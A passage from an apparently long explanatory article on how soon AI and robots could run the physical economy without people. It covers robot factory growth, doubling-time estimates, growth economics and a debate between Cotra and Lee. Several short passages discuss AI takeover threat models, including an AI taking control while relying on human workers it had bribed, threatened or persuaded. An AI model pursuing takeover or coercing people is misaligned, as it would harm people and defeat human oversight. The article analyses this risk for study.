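| 99.9% | 500 | 51,000 tonnes |
| 100% | No limit | No limit from imports |

Once the stock of imported parts runs out, the number of working machines can fall quickly, because nearly every machine contains some. If each machine has ten imported parts, and each part lasts ten years on average and fails at random, an average machine loses one a year. Only 37% of the machines would still run after one year and 5% after three, although most of the other parts in the failed machines would still work. Reusing those parts would slow the decline but not stop it.

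Measuring by mass also understates how hard the last few percent are to make. A designer can add a machine that makes a missing part, but that machine may need other missing parts. If each missing part leads on average to k more, a list of 1,000 missing parts grows to 1,000/(1 − k). That is 2,000 parts if k is 0.5 and 10,000 if k is 0.9, and the list grows without limit if k is 1 or more.

A robot's processor weighs a few grams, but making it takes a fab, hundreds of process tools, and a lithography scanner whose mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. Bearings are easier to make. Automatic machines already form and grind the steel balls, so a system that makes its own bearings would mainly need the specialized grinding machines and suitable steel.

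*The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a January 2026 blog post, argues for building a nearly closed set of industries first and putting off some processes, including semiconductors. This is sensible for a company that can keep buying chips. Chips are light and easy to stockpile, so the system could grow a great deal before it needed its own fab, but until then it would depend on the people who run other companies' fabs.

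### Machine-building in 2026

Machine tools come closest to making copies of themselves. A good machining shop can cut most of the metal parts for another lathe or milling machine, and often runs unattended at night. People still do much of the final assembly, and on some of the most accurate machines a skilled worker scrapes the sliding surfaces flat by hand, removing a few thousandths of a millimeter at a time.

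Construction is less automated. On some sites robots mark out floor plans, drill ceilings, tie reinforcing bars or print concrete walls, and a few excavators dig without a driver. Crews do most of the pipework and wiring. They also lift the production machines into place, level them, connect them and get them working together.

The work of building machines, plants and robots limits how fast a new industry can grow. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant might take six to ten months. Factories that could make 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers to build them, and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

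Several companies now advertise plants where robots build robots. Four stages that the NASA team proposed for developing a self-copying factory are a useful yardstick:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy then does the same.
2. The robot also assembles other useful products.
3. It gets only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and has to make the parts.
4. It gets only minerals and has to make the metal.

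None of the recent announcements clearly reaches even the first stage. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that robots at UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou help with testing as well as handling parts. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives the plant's floor area as 14,000 square meters. At full capacity, the plant would make about 0.07 robots per square foot a year, slightly less than the 0.1 cars per square foot that Denain and Rivière report for car factories. By this measure, it resembles an ordinary assembly plant.

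*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) reports on a similar plant run by the German company Agile Robots. In October the Chinese carmaker XPENG began automated production of its IRON humanoid. *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (Electrical Technology, 2026) calls this a world first, but FANUC's robots have helped build other robots for more than 20 years, so at most XPENG is the first to build humanoids this way.

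Final assembly is also a small part of the work of making a humanoid. If 40,000 to 120,000 people working 2,000 hours a year can assemble 10 million humanoids, each robot takes only 8 to 24 hours of labor. Replacing all of these workers would still leave the work of making motors, gears, magnets and chips. A line in Foshan finishes a humanoid every 30 minutes, and according to *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, its main constraints are actuators, gearboxes and magnets. Denain and Rivière find that the world's supply of precision gearboxes would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable gearbox went into one. They expect suppliers to expand, since making these gearboxes requires micrometer-level accuracy but not a cleanroom.

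### "The Industrial Explosion"

If machines could produce everything needed to make more machines without people, their number could grow exponentially. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a "rough research note" from the research organization Forethought. They expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, and industrial growth to follow in three stages.

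In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones while an AI gives each of them advice in real time, improves processes and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

- Individual workers could produce about twice as much. Studies suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
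- Better planning could add a factor of about three, roughly the gap between top firms and the average firm.
- Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could move to manual work and double the workforce.

These multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim objects that they assume a normal distribution of worker productivity. If a few workers are far better than the rest, the possible gain is larger.

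Other problems suggest the estimate is too high. Top firms often have better equipment, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, and advice cannot supply that. Countries where most people already do manual work have too few office workers to double the manual workforce. Machines also set the pace in many plants. Giving a technician better instructions doesn't make an etch tool process wafers faster. Tenfold output would also take far more ore and electricity, unless the AI cut waste enormously. The estimate is more plausible for building sites and poorly run workshops than for a modern fab.

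In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human physical labor and can build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar picture a network of factories that make parts for one another and have closure only as a group. They don't expect any single robot to copy itself. *Toward deep automation* likewise argues that machines can make machines without hordes of robots building robots.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at a very small scale. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, so small machines might too. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as a rough limit on how fast machine populations could double. When a commenter objected that evolution may not have found the fastest design, one of the two agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term.

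### Two estimates of the doubling time

Both estimates are for the start of the second stage, with present-day physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

The first asks how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment. US manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value that year:

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The note gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, because Vernon's *Manufacturing and the US Economy* puts the sector's contribution at about $3 trillion.

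Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the result. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would slow growth a little. The calculation also leaves out labor, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. AI management could also make the factories two to four times as productive, which brings the estimate down to a year or less.

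The second estimate asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, three times the hours, and is twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 of work. If it costs $100,000 to make:

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Davidson and Hadshar call this too simple. A robot's price covers only a small share of the factory's cost, which the owner may pay off over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories has to double too, and the factory part of a robot's cost rises tenfold. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Both problems are smaller when robots double more slowly, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one to two years. They then halve it, assuming that human thinking makes up half the cost of a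 robot and that AI would supply that thinking almost free. The result is again about a year or less, though they give this method less weight.

The two results agree partly because both rely on rough adjustments by a factor of two or more. The note's main text gives an expected doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

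Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as production gets cheaper. They estimate that the number of robots doubles one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 1.5, and so on. After 18 doublings, in just under six years, robots would be doubling in less than a week, but there would be 262,000 times as many of them. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits from natural resources.

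### Testing the assumptions

The five-month figure depends heavily on **robots being as able as people**. A robot that works three times a person's hours at a quarter of the speed does only $30,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would need 3.3 years to pay for itself. If it wore out after three years, it would never earn enough to replace itself. If it cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in a year. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes forecasts that expect powerful AI to "solve robotics" without specifying what has to be solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is also skeptical of robots that can supposedly do everything a person can, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*.

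**Value added as new machines.** Much of manufacturing's $2.6 trillion comes from products such as food, medicines and fuel, and a bakery cannot switch to making lathes. The calculation therefore applies only to an industry that people have already rebuilt to make machines. The $5.4 trillion of capital also excludes mines and power plants.

If new machines start producing immediately, capital grows at a yearly rate of sY/K − d, where Y is yearly value added, K is capital, s is the share of Y that goes into new capital rather than being consumed, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by that rate.

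| Share of output reinvested | Doubling time without wear | With 8% wear a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 20% | 7.2 years | 43 years |

The top left figure is below two years because new machines help to build the next ones. In the comments, an author says the analysis implicitly assumes full reinvestment, and that growth would be five times slower at today's reinvestment rate of 20%. Accounting for wear, it would be about 25 times slower, because most of the investment would only replace old machines.

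**Energy.** One commenter argues that a solar-powered factory cannot double in less time than its panels take to generate the energy used to make them, which is one to four years. Energy does limit growth, but doubling can be slightly faster than that. If panels generate that energy in a year and all of it goes into making more panels, their number doubles in about eight months. If half the energy goes to the rest of the factory, doubling takes 1.4 years, or 5.5 years with the slowest panels. Another commenter replies that no law of physics requires panels to take a year to generate the energy used to make them, which matters for future panels but not for today's.

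**Mines.** Another critic says getting from exploration to a feasible plan for a new mine takes more than a decade, followed by 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of building. One of the authors replies that a three-year wait doesn't have to mean a three-year doubling time, because companies could start eight times as many mines at once. That works for building if enough known deposits are ready, but finding and studying new ones is harder to speed up.

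### Binder's whole-economy calculation

The most detailed reply comes from a supporter, Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output roughly every year. The estimate uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other, along with data on equipment and wear. Steel, electricity and ore therefore have to grow along with the factories, which fixes the main flaw in Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate.

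Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* treats 398 industries, plus robots and computing, as one system and calculates von Neumann's maximum growth rate. The calculation assumes $30,000 robots, mines that need twice as much capital, and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders use materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction, which is closer to typical building times in China than in the West.

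| Use of factories | All output reinvested | With some consumption |
|---|---|---|
| As in a national emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates doubling times of four to eight months once producers adapt their methods to fast growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, and that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double at today's costs.

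Getting there would also take time, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models an automated sector that grows at a rate g while the old economy invests a share s of its output in it. If producing a year's output takes v years' worth of output in capital, total output first doubles after

ln(1 + gv/s) / g years

With g = 0.59, the rate that gives the 1.2-year doubling time, and v = 1.5, this takes about three years if the old economy invests 20% of its output and five years if it invests 5%. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time.

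All of this assumes that machines can do every necessary job. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder about the series, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's summary in Part 1 is compatible with this comment, since it treats full automation as a question about technology that is outside the scope of the economic model.

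The tables also average over very different products. In the comments on Part 1, a reader suggests that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips need only a small share of total capital and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times, but accepts that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader sector. Precision gearboxes or scanner mirrors could also be bottlenecks of this kind. If the supply of one such part doubled only every three years while everything else doubled every year, supply would meet only a quarter of demand after three years.

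## How few people an automated economy could run on

A task that only people can do limits an economy in the same way as a scarce gearbox. If machines do a share f of the work at no cost, each product needs only 1 − f times as much human work as before. If a fixed workforce moves to the remaining tasks, output therefore rises by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Automating 99% of the work could cut the workforce needed for the same output by a factor of up to 100, or let the same workforce staff up to 100 times as many plants. But output would fall to zero if nobody did the remaining 1%.

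### Working around a scarce task

The formula assumes that tasks are combined in fixed proportions, but real producers can vary them somewhat. A plant that is short of mechanics can keep spare machines or replace a whole pump instead of repairing it. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, producers cut their relative use of it by σ percent. At σ = 0, they can't substitute at all. When σ is below 1, a limited amount of any one task caps output, even if the others are unlimited.

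Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put such tasks into a standard growth model. If machines are unlimited and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, their equations imply that output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Any of these, with no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 0 |
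| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 0 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Substitution therefore greatly affects how rich a nearly automated economy could be, but not whether it could run without people. The gains also depend on workers changing jobs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses σ = 0.3 and puts cognitive work at a third of the economy. It calculates that perfectly automating all of that work would raise output by less than a fifth if no workers changed jobs. Under the same assumption, its formula gives a factor of about 7 for automating 99% of the economy, compared with 720 if displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs.

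The zeros disappear only if σ is above 1. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, illustrate this with the extreme case in which machines and people are interchangeable:

output = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, B is output per worker, and A is how many machines a machine can build in a year. If L falls to zero, the machines still produce AK. For that to happen, machines would need a way to do or avoid every task people do now, even if the method is wasteful, such as scrapping a truck when a tire wears out. An economy that could do this would have reached adequacy.

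Only some tasks have to pass this test. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines can multiply quickly if they replace people in making machines, even if consumer goods still need human labor. Jones and Tonetti give running a kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building as examples of work that people will probably do for decades, but of these, an economy of machines would need only the rewiring.

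### How weak links slow growth

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the American private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if it had automated no more tasks after that year. They project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates the way computer making has, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060, provided machines eventually take over every task. If people keep doing 5% of tasks forever, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they get better at those tasks.

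These dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate how fast industries automated in the past, a step they call heroic. If the true pace was half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes an earlier version of their paper, in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come earlier.

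Income statistics might show little sign that full automation was close. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income because their tasks are scarce and essential.

High pay for those tasks is also a reason to automate them. Trammell and Korinek show that if someone can build a machine for every job at some fixed cost, however high, rising wages eventually make the machine worth buying. A factory owner today may sensibly keep one worker to set out boxes of parts instead of buying a robot. If the economy were 100 times as productive, the owner would probably have to pay that worker far more, and would have reason to reconsider the robot.

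### How many people it takes today

The table is a starting point for a rough count of the people who keep the physical economy running. It uses rounded Bureau of Labor Statistics employment figures for the United States in about 2024.

| Work | US jobs |
|---|---|
| Construction | 8.2 million |
| Installation, maintenance and repair, in all industries | 6 million |
| Utilities | 0.6 million |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 0.6 million |
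| Chips and other electronic components | 0.4 million |

The rows add up to nearly 16 million, but some workers, such as mechanics at power stations, appear twice, so the true total is perhaps 15 million. Adding the rest of manufacturing, which makes the steel, pumps and machine tools, brings the total to about 27 million, or roughly a sixth of American jobs.

This count includes people whom an economy that only has to sustain machines wouldn't need, such as those who build houses and repair family cars. But it leaves out truck drivers, the farmers who feed all these workers, and everyone abroad, including TSMC's employees and the people who make its scanners. It also gives every job equal weight, although losing a few hundred specialists in scanner mirrors could do more damage than losing 100,000 house builders.

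Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Spending gives a way to check this. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI chips, data centers and their power, that would pay for the output of about 30 million people at the world average of about $33,000 per worker per year, or 5 to 6 million at the American average of about $180,000. The supply chain includes both Taiwanese engineers and Congolese miners, so the number is probably in between.

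Spending shows how many people work for AI, but not the smallest number that could keep it going. A chip industry a tenth of the size would still need a quartz mine, a scanner factory and a supplier for each chemical, so the minimum workforce may not shrink in proportion.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole system and count how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. The closest published map is an online atlas by Globaia, which traces AI's physical supply chain through 109 stages and 394 sites in 15 countries. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The atlas describes its coverage in stages and sites, not workers. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links make an economy easier to harm, since damage to one of them can be very costly.

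### Self-sufficient AI

By Cotra's definition, self-sufficient AI must be able to keep copying itself indefinitely without people. At first, the AIs might increase their numbers by compressing themselves so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make chips, build power plants and invent replacements for resources that ran out.

The definition depends on what work robots have taken over as well as what they could do. If robots could maintain power stations but people still did the work, too few robots might be in place when the people died. Cotra doubts that robots' abilities would stay ahead of their actual use for more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would hurry to automate. Cotra is mainly interested in whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy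 itself, but an AI might be able to take control while still relying on human workers.

Cotra and Lee give very different forecasts:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date | Within 5 years | In about 20 years |
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No figure | Under 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

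Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first. In the Planned Obsolescence post on milestones, AI research reaches adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn mining, electrical work and chipmaking. The main remaining task would be to build and deploy enough robots.

Lee's evidence is that robots have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits are the reason. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could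 predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Starship is a weaker precedent for Lee's argument than Waymo, because a lunch delivery is worth only a few dollars and chip companies have far more to gain from a working robot. Waymo's product was valuable and well funded, but the last fraction of a percent still took years.

### How fast robots could multiply

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. When Cotra asks whether he would extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year, Lee accepts that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts.

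If production started at Cotra's estimate of 10,000 humanoids a year and doubled annually, the total built would reach about 10 million after ten years, pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and pass a billion in the seventeenth. Both forecasters could accept this growth rate and still disagree about whether today's robots are good enough for the count to start now, and whether AI needs 10 million robots or 100 million. Suppliers would also have to expand, because production would pass 500,000 a year in the seventh year, and Denain and Rivière find that today's supply of precision gearboxes would run out at that level.

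Lee's other objection is that robots wear out too quickly. A short working life matters much less while production is doubling every year, because seven-eighths of all the robots ever built are then less than three years old. Once growth stops, a fleet of 10 million robots that last three years needs 3.3 million replacements a year, while one whose robots last 15 years needs about 670,000.

Lee concedes that if AI needed only a thousand robot bodies, it could keep replacing broken ones. Cotra adds that AI might not need humanoids at all, because very intelligent systems could direct laboratory work leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this is possible but could take decades. The arrival of such machines is much harder to predict than robot production, because nobody has a prototype.

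### Scattered jobs and the last 1%

Collier, the moderator, asked how anyone would automate the thousands of products behind a chip, many of which offer little profit. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do it. Programmers once wrote separate software for arithmetic and chess, but broad training later produced models that could write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

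Lee expects specialized machines to keep needing a person for the last 1% to 5% of a job. Companies would then expand the whole system, including its workers, so output could grow enormously while the economy got no closer to running without people.

Lee also argues that the remaining jobs are too scattered for a small workforce to cover. People climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect fibers, and cut trees in remote forests. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be there.

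The number of people an automated economy needs depends mostly on how long each site can go without a visit. Suppose it has a million sites, each visit takes four hours including travel, and each person works 1,800 hours a year.

| How often a site needs someone | People needed for a million sites |
|---|---|
| Always | 4.9 million |
| Once a day | 810,000 |
| Once a week | 116,000 |
| Once a month | 27,000 |
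| Once a year | 2,200 |

By this arithmetic, the number of people a site needs depends more on how long it can run unattended than on how many hours of human work remain. A site that needs ten minutes of immediate help at random times every day takes as many people as one that needs help all day. Some solar farms and hydroelectric stations may already belong near the bottom of the table, with the sites that need the fewest people. A chip fab belongs at the top because batches of wafers put on hold need decisions around the clock, although people could make many of those decisions remotely.

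The table allows four hours for travel, which is not enough to reach a remote mine. It also assumes that any worker can do any job. If each site needed an electrician, a welder and a pump mechanic on different visits, the numbers below the top row would triple.

### AI directing human workers

AI could reduce that last problem by telling workers what to do. Cotra suggests a milestone short of self-sufficiency, in which AI runs the economy through millions of robots and about a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces. These unskilled workers would replace a fab's specialists. This resembles the first stage described in "The Industrial Explosion", but with far fewer people.

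Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people would refuse. He doesn't believe a thousand people would be enough and suggests tens of millions, though he says he hasn't worked out the number.

A thousand people could make 450,000 four-hour visits a year, so each of a million sites would get a visit about once every two years. Few of the plants and mines in the earlier sections could run that long without one. Tens of thousands of people could visit each site every month, which is enough for some simple offshore gas platforms. Lee is therefore probably right that a thousand people would be too few, but his tens of millions would be too many if most sites could run for a month between visits.

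AI advice could replace much of a technician's training, but it couldn't supply the feel of a seal settling into its groove, or know-how that nobody has recorded.

The number matters to Cotra because of the risk of an AI takeover. An AI that needs a million people depends on the cooperation of a large part of society. If it needs only hundreds or a few thousand, it could rely on people it had bribed, threatened or persuaded to help.

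### What Cotra and Lee would watch

Over the next two or three years, the two would look at many of the same signs.

| Sign | Who would watch it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra | DeepMind's five-fingered hand managed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts |
| Number of humanoids | Both | Perhaps 10,000 a year, with much larger plants starting up |
| Price and ease of repair | Lee | Prices from $13,500; wrist and forearm faults led Figure to redesign its robot |
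| Skill at unfamiliar tasks | Both | Figure's robots completed 56% of trained chores in new homes |
| Automation of chipmaking, power and mining | Cotra | Driverless trucks are spreading; people still do most repairs |

If specialized machines took over more and more work but companies built few humanoids, Cotra would count it as progress toward self-sufficiency. Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential, because he regards humanoids as the "canary in the coal mine".

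So far, the evidence fits Lee's pattern better. Thousands of driverless trucks haul ore, while humanoids mostly move parts. Humanoids are a small minority of the robots that China's State Grid plans to buy, but they would take more than a third of the money. State Grid evidently expects them to do something the cheaper robots cannot.

### Surveys and forecasts of physical work

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, which make up 34% of all working hours. Most of these tasks are possible only in limited settings. According to 최's *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (2026), the study covers about 19,000 tasks in 900 occupations and counts a task even if a robot needs a site designed for it, such as an assembly line. Robots can still do little general repair work, even in highly controlled settings.

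Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A robot with a camera can weld, for example, but automating the whole job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a person. If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, Anthropic expects the share to reach 10% in 40 years, when prices would be about 70% lower. If prices fell by 15% a year instead, as they might with mass production, the same drop would take seven and a half years.

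The range of tasks robots can do is a better guide to self-sufficiency than their cost. Cost affects how soon owners install robots, but an economy without people to hire would have no wages to compare it with. According to Anthropic, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, about 12% of physical work would still be beyond them in 40 years. But nearly all of the 50 years covered by this trend came before robots that learn from demonstrations and language models.

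Other forecasts cover a wide range, partly because they are about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Neura Robotics | Robots take over "every physical task" | 2 to 5 years from August 2026 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| GESDA | Major breakthroughs in robot hardware | Another 15 years of research |
| Expert panel | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
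| Anthropic | Robots are cheaper than people for 10% of job tasks | 40 years, on past price trends |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median of 50 years |

The head of a company that sells robots gives the shortest forecast, in Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task in the next*. GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, like Lee, identifies hardware as the main difficulty. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is even more skeptical. He argues that technologies such as electrification and container shipping each needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

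The expert panel's forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a commercial AI system had to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

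The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% chance by that year. Cotra gives better than even odds that an event that also requires robots, mines and fabs will happen by 2036. Most of the panel would therefore disagree with Cotra about software as well as robots. Lee is closer to Cotra on software. According to Cotra, Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so his doubts are mainly about the physical work.

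The panel may be too cautious about software. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.
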